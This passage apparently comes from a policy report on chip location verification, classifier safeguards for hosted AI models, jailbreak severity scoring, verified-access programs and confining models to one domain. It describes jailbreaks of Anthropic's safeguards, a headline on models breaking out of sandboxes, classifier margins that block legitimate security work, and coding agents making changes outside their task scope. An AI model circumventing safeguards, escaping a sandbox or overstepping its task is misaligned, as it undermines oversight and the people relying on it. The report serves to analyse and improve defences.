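Nvidia moved partway toward such a rule on November 30, 2026, when it announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain what would happen to a company that refused.

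Fleet Intelligence is also poorly suited to the known smuggling cases. Faisal lists the A100, H100, H200 and B200 as the Nvidia chips in the prosecutions. According to Nvidia, the tool supports the H100 and H200 generation but verifies signed data only from newer generations, including the B200's. The A100 isn't in a supported generation. Researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, so the hardware probably isn't what prevents Nvidia from offering signed checks on them.

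### Cost, security and trust

Supporters of location checks have a strong case on feasibility. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, which found that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is about 0.2% of the estimated value of the chips smuggled in 2024. The H100 demonstration used ordinary rented cloud servers, so new landmarks may not be needed everywhere.

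In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Even without that confirmation, Nvidia's decision to require its own tool makes it hard to argue that estimating which country a chip is in is infeasible. The decision is weaker evidence that the method can withstand determined smugglers, because a company that rents out chips openly has little reason to attack the software.

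Nvidia's main objection has been about trust. In 2025 it said that its chips contained "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", and argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit such features. A delay check needs none of these features, because it measures how long a reply takes and reveals nothing to the landmark about the data on the chip. The Decoder reports that software experts told Reuters location checks need not weaken a chip's security. Any added software can have bugs, but large data centers already run programs that report each chip's temperature and power use.

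Chinese officials were still suspicious. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with export rules. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to put the chip bills into the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has an obvious interest in discrediting a measure against smuggling chips to China, but a foreign buyer could reasonably worry about what comes after the location check. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in 2027, which would require a license to operate advanced chips and a check of that license before a chip could connect. Ukraine's experience with Starlink is also a warning, because the accounts that exempted its drones from a speed limit later made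 it possible to slow them.

Location verification could reduce sales if customers who distrust tracked chips turn to Huawei, although Huawei's chips were still far behind Nvidia's when Transformer examined the question in 2025. It could also increase sales, because a government that can verify where chips are has less reason to block sales to whole regions. This matters in Southeast Asia, where American rules issued in November 2026 require licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, complained that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He said he would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped to get their orders approved.

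### Machine tools that lock when moved

Makers of precision machine tools have used a much stricter measure for years. A computer-controlled machine that moves its cutter along five axes can shape a turbine blade for an airliner or a part for a missile. Governments have taken the risk of military use seriously since the 1980s, when they learned that Japan's Toshiba Machine had illegally sold the Soviet Union milling machines suited to making quieter submarine propellers.

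Manufacturers such as DMG Mori now fit many of their machines with a sensor that detects when someone moves them. A moved machine will not run until the manufacturer's staff have confirmed its new location and unlocked it. The sensor needs no satellite signal or internet connection because it only has to detect movement.

The lock suits a machine that weighs several tons, stays in one place for years and needs the manufacturer's engineers to install it. An owner who moves it across the factory has to make a phone call, but this is a minor inconvenience because such moves are rare. AI servers are much lighter, and technicians routinely move them and replace their parts. Smugglers also divert many chips before anyone installs them, so a lock would have to keep a new chip from working until it reached its approved destination. AI Frontiers suggests that chips could deactivate themselves in unauthorized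 places, but warns that making this secure might require more extensive changes to the hardware.

A lock triggered by mistake would also do much more damage than a mistaken location report. It could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers, while the owner would only have to explain a mistaken report. That risk may justify the Chip Security Act's caution about locks, but the caution leaves exported AI chips with weaker protection than some milling machines. There seems to be no public count of the diversions that machine-tool locks have prevented, so it is hard to say how much protection they provide in practice.

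### Chips that stay put

A Chinese company can use a chip without moving it to China by renting it in a Malaysian data center and sending its work over the internet. A location check would correctly place the chip in Malaysia, but it couldn't distinguish the Chinese company from a Malaysian bank renting the same chip. A chip's location is also weak evidence of who controls it. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

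BIS addressed rental separately in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), an overseas data center now needs a license to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. That equals about 760 H100s, or 37% of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. Data centers already above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to comply.

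The rental rule depends on knowing who the customer is, which a landmark cannot be used to check. Nvidia has reportedly begun asking neoclouds for customer lists before allocating chips. Such lists have the same weakness as Ukraine's list of approved Starlink terminals, because a front company can put its own name on the contract.

Even a correct name doesn't show what the customer is computing. A drug company and a weapons laboratory may both train models of how proteins behave, on the same number of chips in the same building, and no location check, however precise, could distinguish them.

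### Hardware that could attest to more

Nvidia's newer chips can already produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that they are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their configuration. Several researchers have proposed extending attestations to also cover how a chip is used.

The least ambitious proposals limit how much computing a chip does or which other chips it can work with. The RAND paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) examines one of each kind. A chip could require a signed license for a certain amount of computing and stop when the license was used up. Or it could exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. This would address the main weakness of caps on individual chips by making it harder to combine many small purchases into a supercomputer. Neither mechanism would identify the purpose of the computing.

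Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check how a developer had trained its models. During training, each chip would occasionally record a short fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would keep a transcript of the training, including the data and settings, and inspectors would later repeat parts of it to see whether they obtained weights that matched the fingerprints. They would not have to examine every chip. If a developer used a fraction $f$ of its chips for an undeclared training run, a random sample of $n$ chips would include at least one of them with probability of about

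$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 10% of the chips were involved, a random sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But this works only if inspectors can sample from all of the developer's chips. A smuggled chip that appears on no list can't be sampled, so verifying how chips are used would still depend on knowing where they are.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) goes further and proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which would monitor the chip's work and enforce agreed rules. Updates could change the rules, so governments would not have to predict every future concern before a chip is made. That flexibility is useful, but it makes control of the updates the most sensitive part of the design. A buyer who worries that a location check might become a kill switch would have far more reason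 to worry about a processor built to enforce rules.

These proposals are much less mature than delay checks, which need only a software update on recent chips. Secure licensing would need hardware that can withstand tampering by an owner with years of physical access. Shavit's scheme leaves some research problems open, including how to make a transcript too difficult to forge. Major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, according to Transformer, so a redesign that began in early 2027 would probably not be ready before 2029. The millions of chips already in use would not have those changes.

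## Screening requests and users of a hosted AI model

Location checks can't show what a chip is computing, but the provider of a hosted AI model receives every request. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic relied on this to sell one model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity filters and was available only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The two cost the same, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) attributes the different names to the safeguards.

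### From request to answer

Fable 5's filters are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that run alongside the main model. A request goes through these steps:

1. The user sends Fable 5 a request.
2. The classifiers check it for potentially harmful work in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. They also look for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing model.
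3. If no classifier fires, Fable 5 answers. A classifier can still interrupt if the answer itself looks harmful.
4. If a classifier fires, a weaker model answers instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic calls the last step a fallback. It is much gentler than a refusal because Opus 4.8, which answers instead, was a very good model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it ranked second on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, four points behind Fable 5. In effect, a fallback caps performance only on certain topics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* later announced automatic fallbacks as an option for developers who connected their own software to the model. Without that option, the classifiers blocked their flagged requests.

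Checking every request thoroughly would be slow and expensive. For Opus 5, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request) and sends only the requests it flags to a slower check. Suppose the probe flags 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and the slower check confirms 99% of the harmful requests it receives and clears 90% of the harmless ones. Together they catch 98% of harmful requests and divert 0.5% of harmless ones, and the slower check runs on only about one request in 20.

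Anthropic also keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including business customers' data, which it promises not to use for training. Customers lose some privacy as a result, but some attacks consist of many requests that each look harmless, and the company can detect these attacks only by comparing the requests.

### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories:

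| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other available models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging a program | Allow |

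Prohibited work helps attackers far more than defenders, though some of it has legitimate uses. For example, security professionals regularly practice evading detection software. Anthropic acknowledges this but blocks such requests because the technique is so common in real attacks.

The distinction between high-risk and low-risk work depends partly on other companies' products. Finding a vulnerability is low-risk if other widely available models could find it too, and high-risk if they couldn't. This is a sensible measure of how much Fable 5 adds to an attacker's abilities, but it's hard to apply. A high-risk request to search a program for flaws can look identical to a low-risk one, and nobody knows how hard the flaws are to find until the model has searched for them. Work that was high-risk can also become low-risk when a competitor releases a better model.

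The classifiers' behavior can differ from the rules in the table. Anthropic lists reverse engineering malware (taking malicious software apart to learn how it works) as a benign use. But by October, Anthropic's help page for security professionals, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), warned that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis.

### The safety margin

A classifier can rarely be certain, so its operator has to decide how much suspicion is enough. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful. Let $H$ be the harm that blocking it would prevent if it is harmful, and $V$ the value that blocking it would destroy if it isn't. Blocking does more good than damage when $pH>(1-p)V$, which means

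$$p>\frac{V}{V+H}.$$

If $H$ is 99 times $V$, the provider should block every request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, even though nearly all requests close to that threshold are harmless. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model can lower the threshold further. If the weaker model preserves 80% of the value of Fable 5's answer and gives an attacker no help, $V$ falls by 80% and the threshold drops to about 0.2%.

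Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it expects to be harmless, and calls them the safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the margin was much larger than in any of the company's earlier launches. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a technique that gets only slightly past the classifiers will reach requests inside the margin, which are very unlikely to be dangerous.

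At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but these interventions affected some users far more than others. In CovertSwarm's *Claude Fable 5*, a security company objected that for people who do security work, "that 5% is the job". If 3% of all sessions were security work and every one triggered a fallback, the overall rate could still be below 5%. Paubox reported similar complaints from cybersecurity professionals after the safeguards blocked their routine defensive work. As in the earlier base-rate example, where misuse was rare, most of the people affected were probably legitimate users.

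The safeguards also interfered with independent tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 and 22.0% overall. These rates imply that about 15% of the tasks triggered a fallback, three times the ceiling Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions.

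The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic at first diverted almost all requests. In the company's earlier tests, the underlying model had outperformed specialized protein models on part of the design of a virus that delivers gene therapies, without any training for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives an older example of the overlap between beneficial and dangerous biology, the blood pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

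On August 7, Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier that, in its tests, cut the number of biology requests diverted from Fable 5 to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new version still generally triggers on harmful content, but it gave no miss rate. Far more questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic argues that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. This is a fair defense of the broad filter, because programmers benefit a lot from the earlier release, while biologists are little worse off than they would be without Fable 5.

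For cybersecurity, Anthropic tried a different proxy in Opus 5. The classifiers let users search for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but block such searches in compiled binaries, the form in which companies usually distribute software. People who have a program's source code are more likely to be responsible for fixing it. The proxy is crude, because anyone can read open-source code and a hospital may have good reason to examine a binary it bought. But a classifier can easily distinguish source code from binaries, and Anthropic expected these classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's.

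Anthropic's Opus 5 system card describes permission to search source code as the only change from Fable 5's safeguards. If so, most interventions on Fable 5 must have involved searches that Anthropic now considers acceptable on a weaker model. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted that the classifiers' trigger rate on FrontierBench had fallen from 42% to 5%, and asked why Anthropic couldn't apply the improvement to Fable. One reason may be that a looser filter is less risky on Opus 5, which finds flaws almost as well as Mythos 5 but is much worse at turning them into working attacks.

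Fable's filters have loosened too. Anthropic adjusted them in September with Fable 5.1, according to *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026). Fable 5.2, released on November 9, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. Both claims can be true if the classifiers have become better at distinguishing harmful requests, but we can't tell whether they have from the number of blocked requests alone.

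### The June 2026 suspension

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government issued an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The order in effect took both products off the market. The government issued it after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw.

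The order was aimed only at foreigners, including those employed by Anthropic, and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Ukraine had collected registrations for its list of approved Starlink terminals, but Anthropic had no such list of American users and no time to make one.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what the Amazon report described. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

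This is strong evidence that the reported behavior gave attackers little they didn't already have. The result for Kimi especially weakens the case for an export control, since the order denied foreigners something that a Chinese model already provided. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but anyone with access to the report and the other models could repeat the comparison.

The government had a better argument for acting quickly than for the form of its order. Officials had evidence that outsiders could get past safeguards that Anthropic had called its strongest ever, and they couldn't immediately know what else the technique would let outsiders do. But an American criminal could have used the technique as easily as a foreign one. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had permission to do this kind of work.

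Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it no specific details of the national security concern in writing. It also argued that recalling every company's models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic is right about the general rule, because no provider can currently prevent every jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

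While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A technique that works 1% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 independent attempts. On a hosted model, however, the provider can use the record of failed attempts to identify the account, and Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, although by Anthropic's own account the technique had added almost nothing to the danger.

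The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which sounds more like licensing the model's release than limiting its export.

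### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had disagreed about how serious the Amazon finding was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0, which means a finding is merely informative, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four measures:

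| Measure | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

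The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it, so a narrow and unreliable technique can still get a high rating if it has revealed, for example, a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the finding stays at CJS-0 whatever the other scores are. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon report would be rated CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe at the time if no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

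Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is the right way to estimate the extra harm it causes, but the same jailbreak scores lower as the models already available improve. If several companies release models with weak safeguards, each a little better at attacks than the last, a jailbreak of any one of them may score low even though attackers have gained a great deal from the whole series. The scale was also written largely by companies whose products it would grade, which is a good reason for governments to do some of the scoring.

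The most serious case is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks many kinds of harmful behavior. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in Fable 5 before its launch and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial test. Anthropic expects someone will eventually find one. Its safeguards are meant to make finding one slow and expensive enough that the company can notice and respond before anyone uses it at scale.

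### Checking the user

When a high-risk capability has both legitimate and malicious uses, even an excellent classifier can't reliably tell them apart by reading requests. Penetration testers, for example, imitate attackers because a test that didn't resemble a real attack would miss the weaknesses that real attackers exploit. The better they do this, the harder it is to distinguish their requests from an attacker's. Their work is legitimate because the system's owner has agreed to it, but that agreement is in a contract or an email, not in the request, and an attacker can easily claim to have one. The provider therefore has to find out who the user is and under what authority they are working.

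Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program. AppSec Santa (2026) describes how an early applicant ran into a block in the morning and had approval the same afternoon. Only what Anthropic knew about the researcher had changed. Since October the program has had three tiers, each with access to Mythos 5.1 and later versions, as Anthropic sets out:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
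| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

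Higher tiers require more proof. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must show a recognized accreditation or similar evidence of its work, and every organization must confirm that it does background checks. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access. All tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious intent.

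The program is much better at verifying who participants are than whether they are authorized to test a particular system. Anthropic asks an in-house testing team to confirm that someone responsible for the systems will authorize each test in advance. This is a promise about future tests, and a dishonest employee could break it even if the company is honest. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data, which gives it a chance to detect such abuse afterward. It also requires stronger login security than a password, because anyone who stole an account would gain its owner's permissions.

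OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, now operates as Daybreak. Its lower tier, Blue, is for defensive work and accepts individuals. Red is for advanced authorized testing and is normally open only to organizations. Approval reduces refusals only on certain models, according to OpenAI:

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
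| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue approval therefore does less for users of OpenAI's stronger models. An independent researcher can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not, through the normal process, on GPT-6.2 Astra. In April, the two companies' positions were nearly reversed. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's relatively broad program with Anthropic's release of its first Mythos model to only about 40 organizations. Now an individual can apply to Anthropic to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work.

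Both companies have also tried to control what a verified user can do with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* introduced a specialized model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set for a test. This should help keep the model out of systems that nobody meant to test, but it offers little protection against a user who lies about the scope.

Anthropic has gone further by giving some customers Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. Since August 21, Mythos 5 has powered scans in Claude Security, a product that searches a customer's code for flaws and suggests fixes. The customer gets a list of findings and can't ask Mythos 5 to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. This is plausible because the product removes most of the model's generality.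 But a list of flaws is useful to attackers too, so the product's safety still depends on whether customers are responsible for the code they scan.

### Safeguards on the newest models

In November, Anthropic kept the two-product arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable, the version everyone can use. Organizations can apply for Mythos through the cyber program or a similar one for the life sciences.

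OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, needs strong safeguards as well. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working exploits for them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later switched off the cyber safeguards on both models for a test, and both solved its hardest simulated network attack, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Because the safeguards were off, the test did not measure how well they block such attacks.

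SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade biological screening. Every version with full production safeguards refused throughout, but an early version rarely refused when OpenAI switched off its classifiers. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

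One layer of protection can catch what another misses. If a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests and the model refuses 90% of those, only 0.1% get an answer, compared with nearly 1% if the model rarely refuses. The benefit is smaller if the same jailbreak defeats both layers, which is quite possible when both respond to the wording of a request.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Verification gives AI companies power over who can defend themselves with the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its first Mythos model, and that more than 200 companies and governments had access by June. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets the companies profit from capabilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

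The conflict of interest is greater when the company approving applications competes with the applicants. Anthropic sells its own security scanner, and outside firms need its approval for each rival product they want to build on Mythos. So far, Anthropic accepts applications only for defensive products in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic has a real safety reason for this rule, but the rule also gives it influence over its competitors' products.

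Applicants can also be turned down for reasons they can do little about. Anthropic considers the laws of the country where an organization operates and the risk that someone could force the organization to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns about diversion are reasonable, but a hospital's security team in a country whose laws raise concern may need the same help as one in Ohio.

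Someone still has to decide who gets the unfiltered model, because giving it to everyone would help attackers as well as defenders, and giving it to nobody would block legitimate testers. The government's attempt to restrict access in June was far blunter than either company's program. Neither company has complete control, since a defender it rejects can try a competitor or an open-weight model, though these may be weaker.

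The objection is therefore a better argument for limiting the companies' discretion than for ending verification. The companies could publish how many applicants they reject and why, and let an independent body hear appeals. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic makes that decision too.

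## Confining a general model to one stated domain

Anthropic's classifiers block a list of harms and allow everything else. A firm that uses a general model to answer tax questions may instead want it to refuse everything else. With this whitelist of topics, as with Ukraine's whitelist of terminals, nobody has to identify every unwanted case in advance. The tax assistant will refuse to write ransomware even if nobody at the firm has thought about ransomware. It will also refuse to write a poem, but that does little damage because the user can ask another chatbot.

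Firms may want to confine a general model to one domain because off-topic answers can embarrass them, add to their computing bills or breach regulations. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that a developer turned the support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a free coding assistant, but Chipotle has called a widely shared example fake and said that the chatbot can't write code. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant meant to explain the settings of clinical research software. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, even a good recommendation could breach regulations.

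### Stating the domain in a prompt

Developers typically confine a model with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this method with 21 single-purpose assistants, including one for human resources and one for banking. Each assistant received 3,351 off-topic questions from a general-knowledge test. Another model then rewrote the questions to look like the assistant's normal business while asking for the same information.

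| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best hosted models of 2025 did well, but the open-weight ones were easy to fool. Adding an instruction after the user's message to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt helped some models a lot. It raised Llama's refusal rate for disguised questions to 85% and hardly affected its on-topic answers. But it cut Gemma-3 (27B)'s acceptance rate for legitimate questions from 74% to 37%.

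Many real restrictions concern topics much closer to the assistant's job than general knowledge is to banking, such as a rule that a bank's chatbot may describe the bank's products but not recommend investments. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on rules of this kind, written for eight simulated organizations. The models handled at least 97% of plain permitted requests correctly, but they refused only 13% to 40% of plain forbidden requests and 3% to 20% of disguised ones. GPT-5 had the lowest score on both kinds of forbidden request, compared with 98% in the other test. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because *Compass* required an explicit refusal and would fail a chatbot that simply changed the subject. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that models recognize distant topics much better than closely related ones.

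Newer models still struggle when a request is partly in scope. Suppose a food company's chatbot may describe products but not give medical advice, and a customer with diabetes asks which lunch to order. The right response describes the lunches and leaves out medical advice. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 900 such requests. Error rates ranged from 16% for GPT-5.5 to 49% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and averaged 33%. They also tested five of the models on simpler requests that involved one rule at a time, and found error rates of only 2% to 4%.

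The true average is probably higher. An AI judge graded the responses, and in a check against human labels it missed 30% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in 5% of the correct responses. If those rates hold for the whole set, the models got about 44% of the mixed requests wrong.

Liu and colleagues also tried 30 mixed requests on each of three chatbots already in use in the American cities of Tampa, Denver and Seabrook. The chatbots got 44 of the 90 wrong. The researchers chose difficult requests, so ordinary residents will see fewer errors. But mixed requests are common. Of 1,000 real exchanges with deployed chatbots, 48% involved more than one rule, and these were about three times as likely to go wrong.

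Some violations happen only because nobody stated the scope. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code made out-of-scope changes in 13, 54 and 24 of 128 programming tasks, respectively. When the researchers stated what each task covered, none of the agents made out-of-scope changes. However, nobody was trying to mislead these agents, and a clear instruction is much less effective against a user who wants the model to break it.

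### A bound that holds for every prompt

Tests like these cover only the disguises the testers thought of. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit that holds whatever the user types.

Let $L$ be the general model, and let $L(y|x)$ be the probability that it responds to the prompt $x$ with exactly the text $y$. Both are sequences of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of all such sequences. The target domain $\mathbb{T}$ is a subset of $\mathbb{S}$. The forbidden set $\mathbb{F}$ contains the answers outside $\mathbb{T}$ that someone might want to extract or that could do harm, so it leaves out gibberish. The model is $\epsilon_y$-atomic-certified for an answer $y$ if

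$$\forall x\in\mathbb{S}:\ L(y|x)\leq\epsilon_y,$$

and it is $\epsilon$-domain-certified with respect to $\mathbb{F}$ if one limit holds for every forbidden answer:

$$\forall x\in\mathbb{S},\ y\in\mathbb{F}:\ L(y|x)\leq\epsilon.$$

An ordinary language model has no useful certificate, because some prompt may make almost any answer likely. Emde and colleagues therefore add a guide model $G$, a small language model trained only on text from the target domain. The guide never receives the prompt. It assigns a probability $G(y)$ to the answer alone, which is a measure of how typical the answer is of the domain. Their method, called VALID, works as follows:

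1. $L$ writes a candidate answer $y$, which is $N_y$ tokens long.
2. The system computes $\log_2\frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)}$, which is large if the general model finds the answer far likelier than the guide does.
3. If the result is at most $kN_y$, where $k$ is a threshold that the operator sets, the user receives $y$.
4. Otherwise the system discards $y$ and $L$ tries again, up to $T$ times in total. If every candidate fails, the system abstains.

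The threshold grows with the length of the answer because the two models' disagreement adds up token by token. If $M$ is the whole system, then

$$\forall x\in\mathbb{S}:\ M(y|x)\leq 2^{kN_y}\cdot T\cdot G(y).$$

An answer $y$ can pass step 3 only if $L(y|x)\leq 2^{kN_y}G(y)$. The chance that $L$ writes $y$ and the system accepts it is therefore at most $2^{kN_y}G(y)$ on each try, and there are at most $T$ tries. This bound doesn't depend on the prompt $x$, so no prompt can raise it.

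Suppose that a tax assistant has $k=2$ and $T=1$, and consider answers of ten tokens:

| | Tax answer | Off-topic answer | Same off-topic answer, with a jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability per token under $L$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability per token under $G$ | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $\log_2$ of the ratio, per token | 1.0 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
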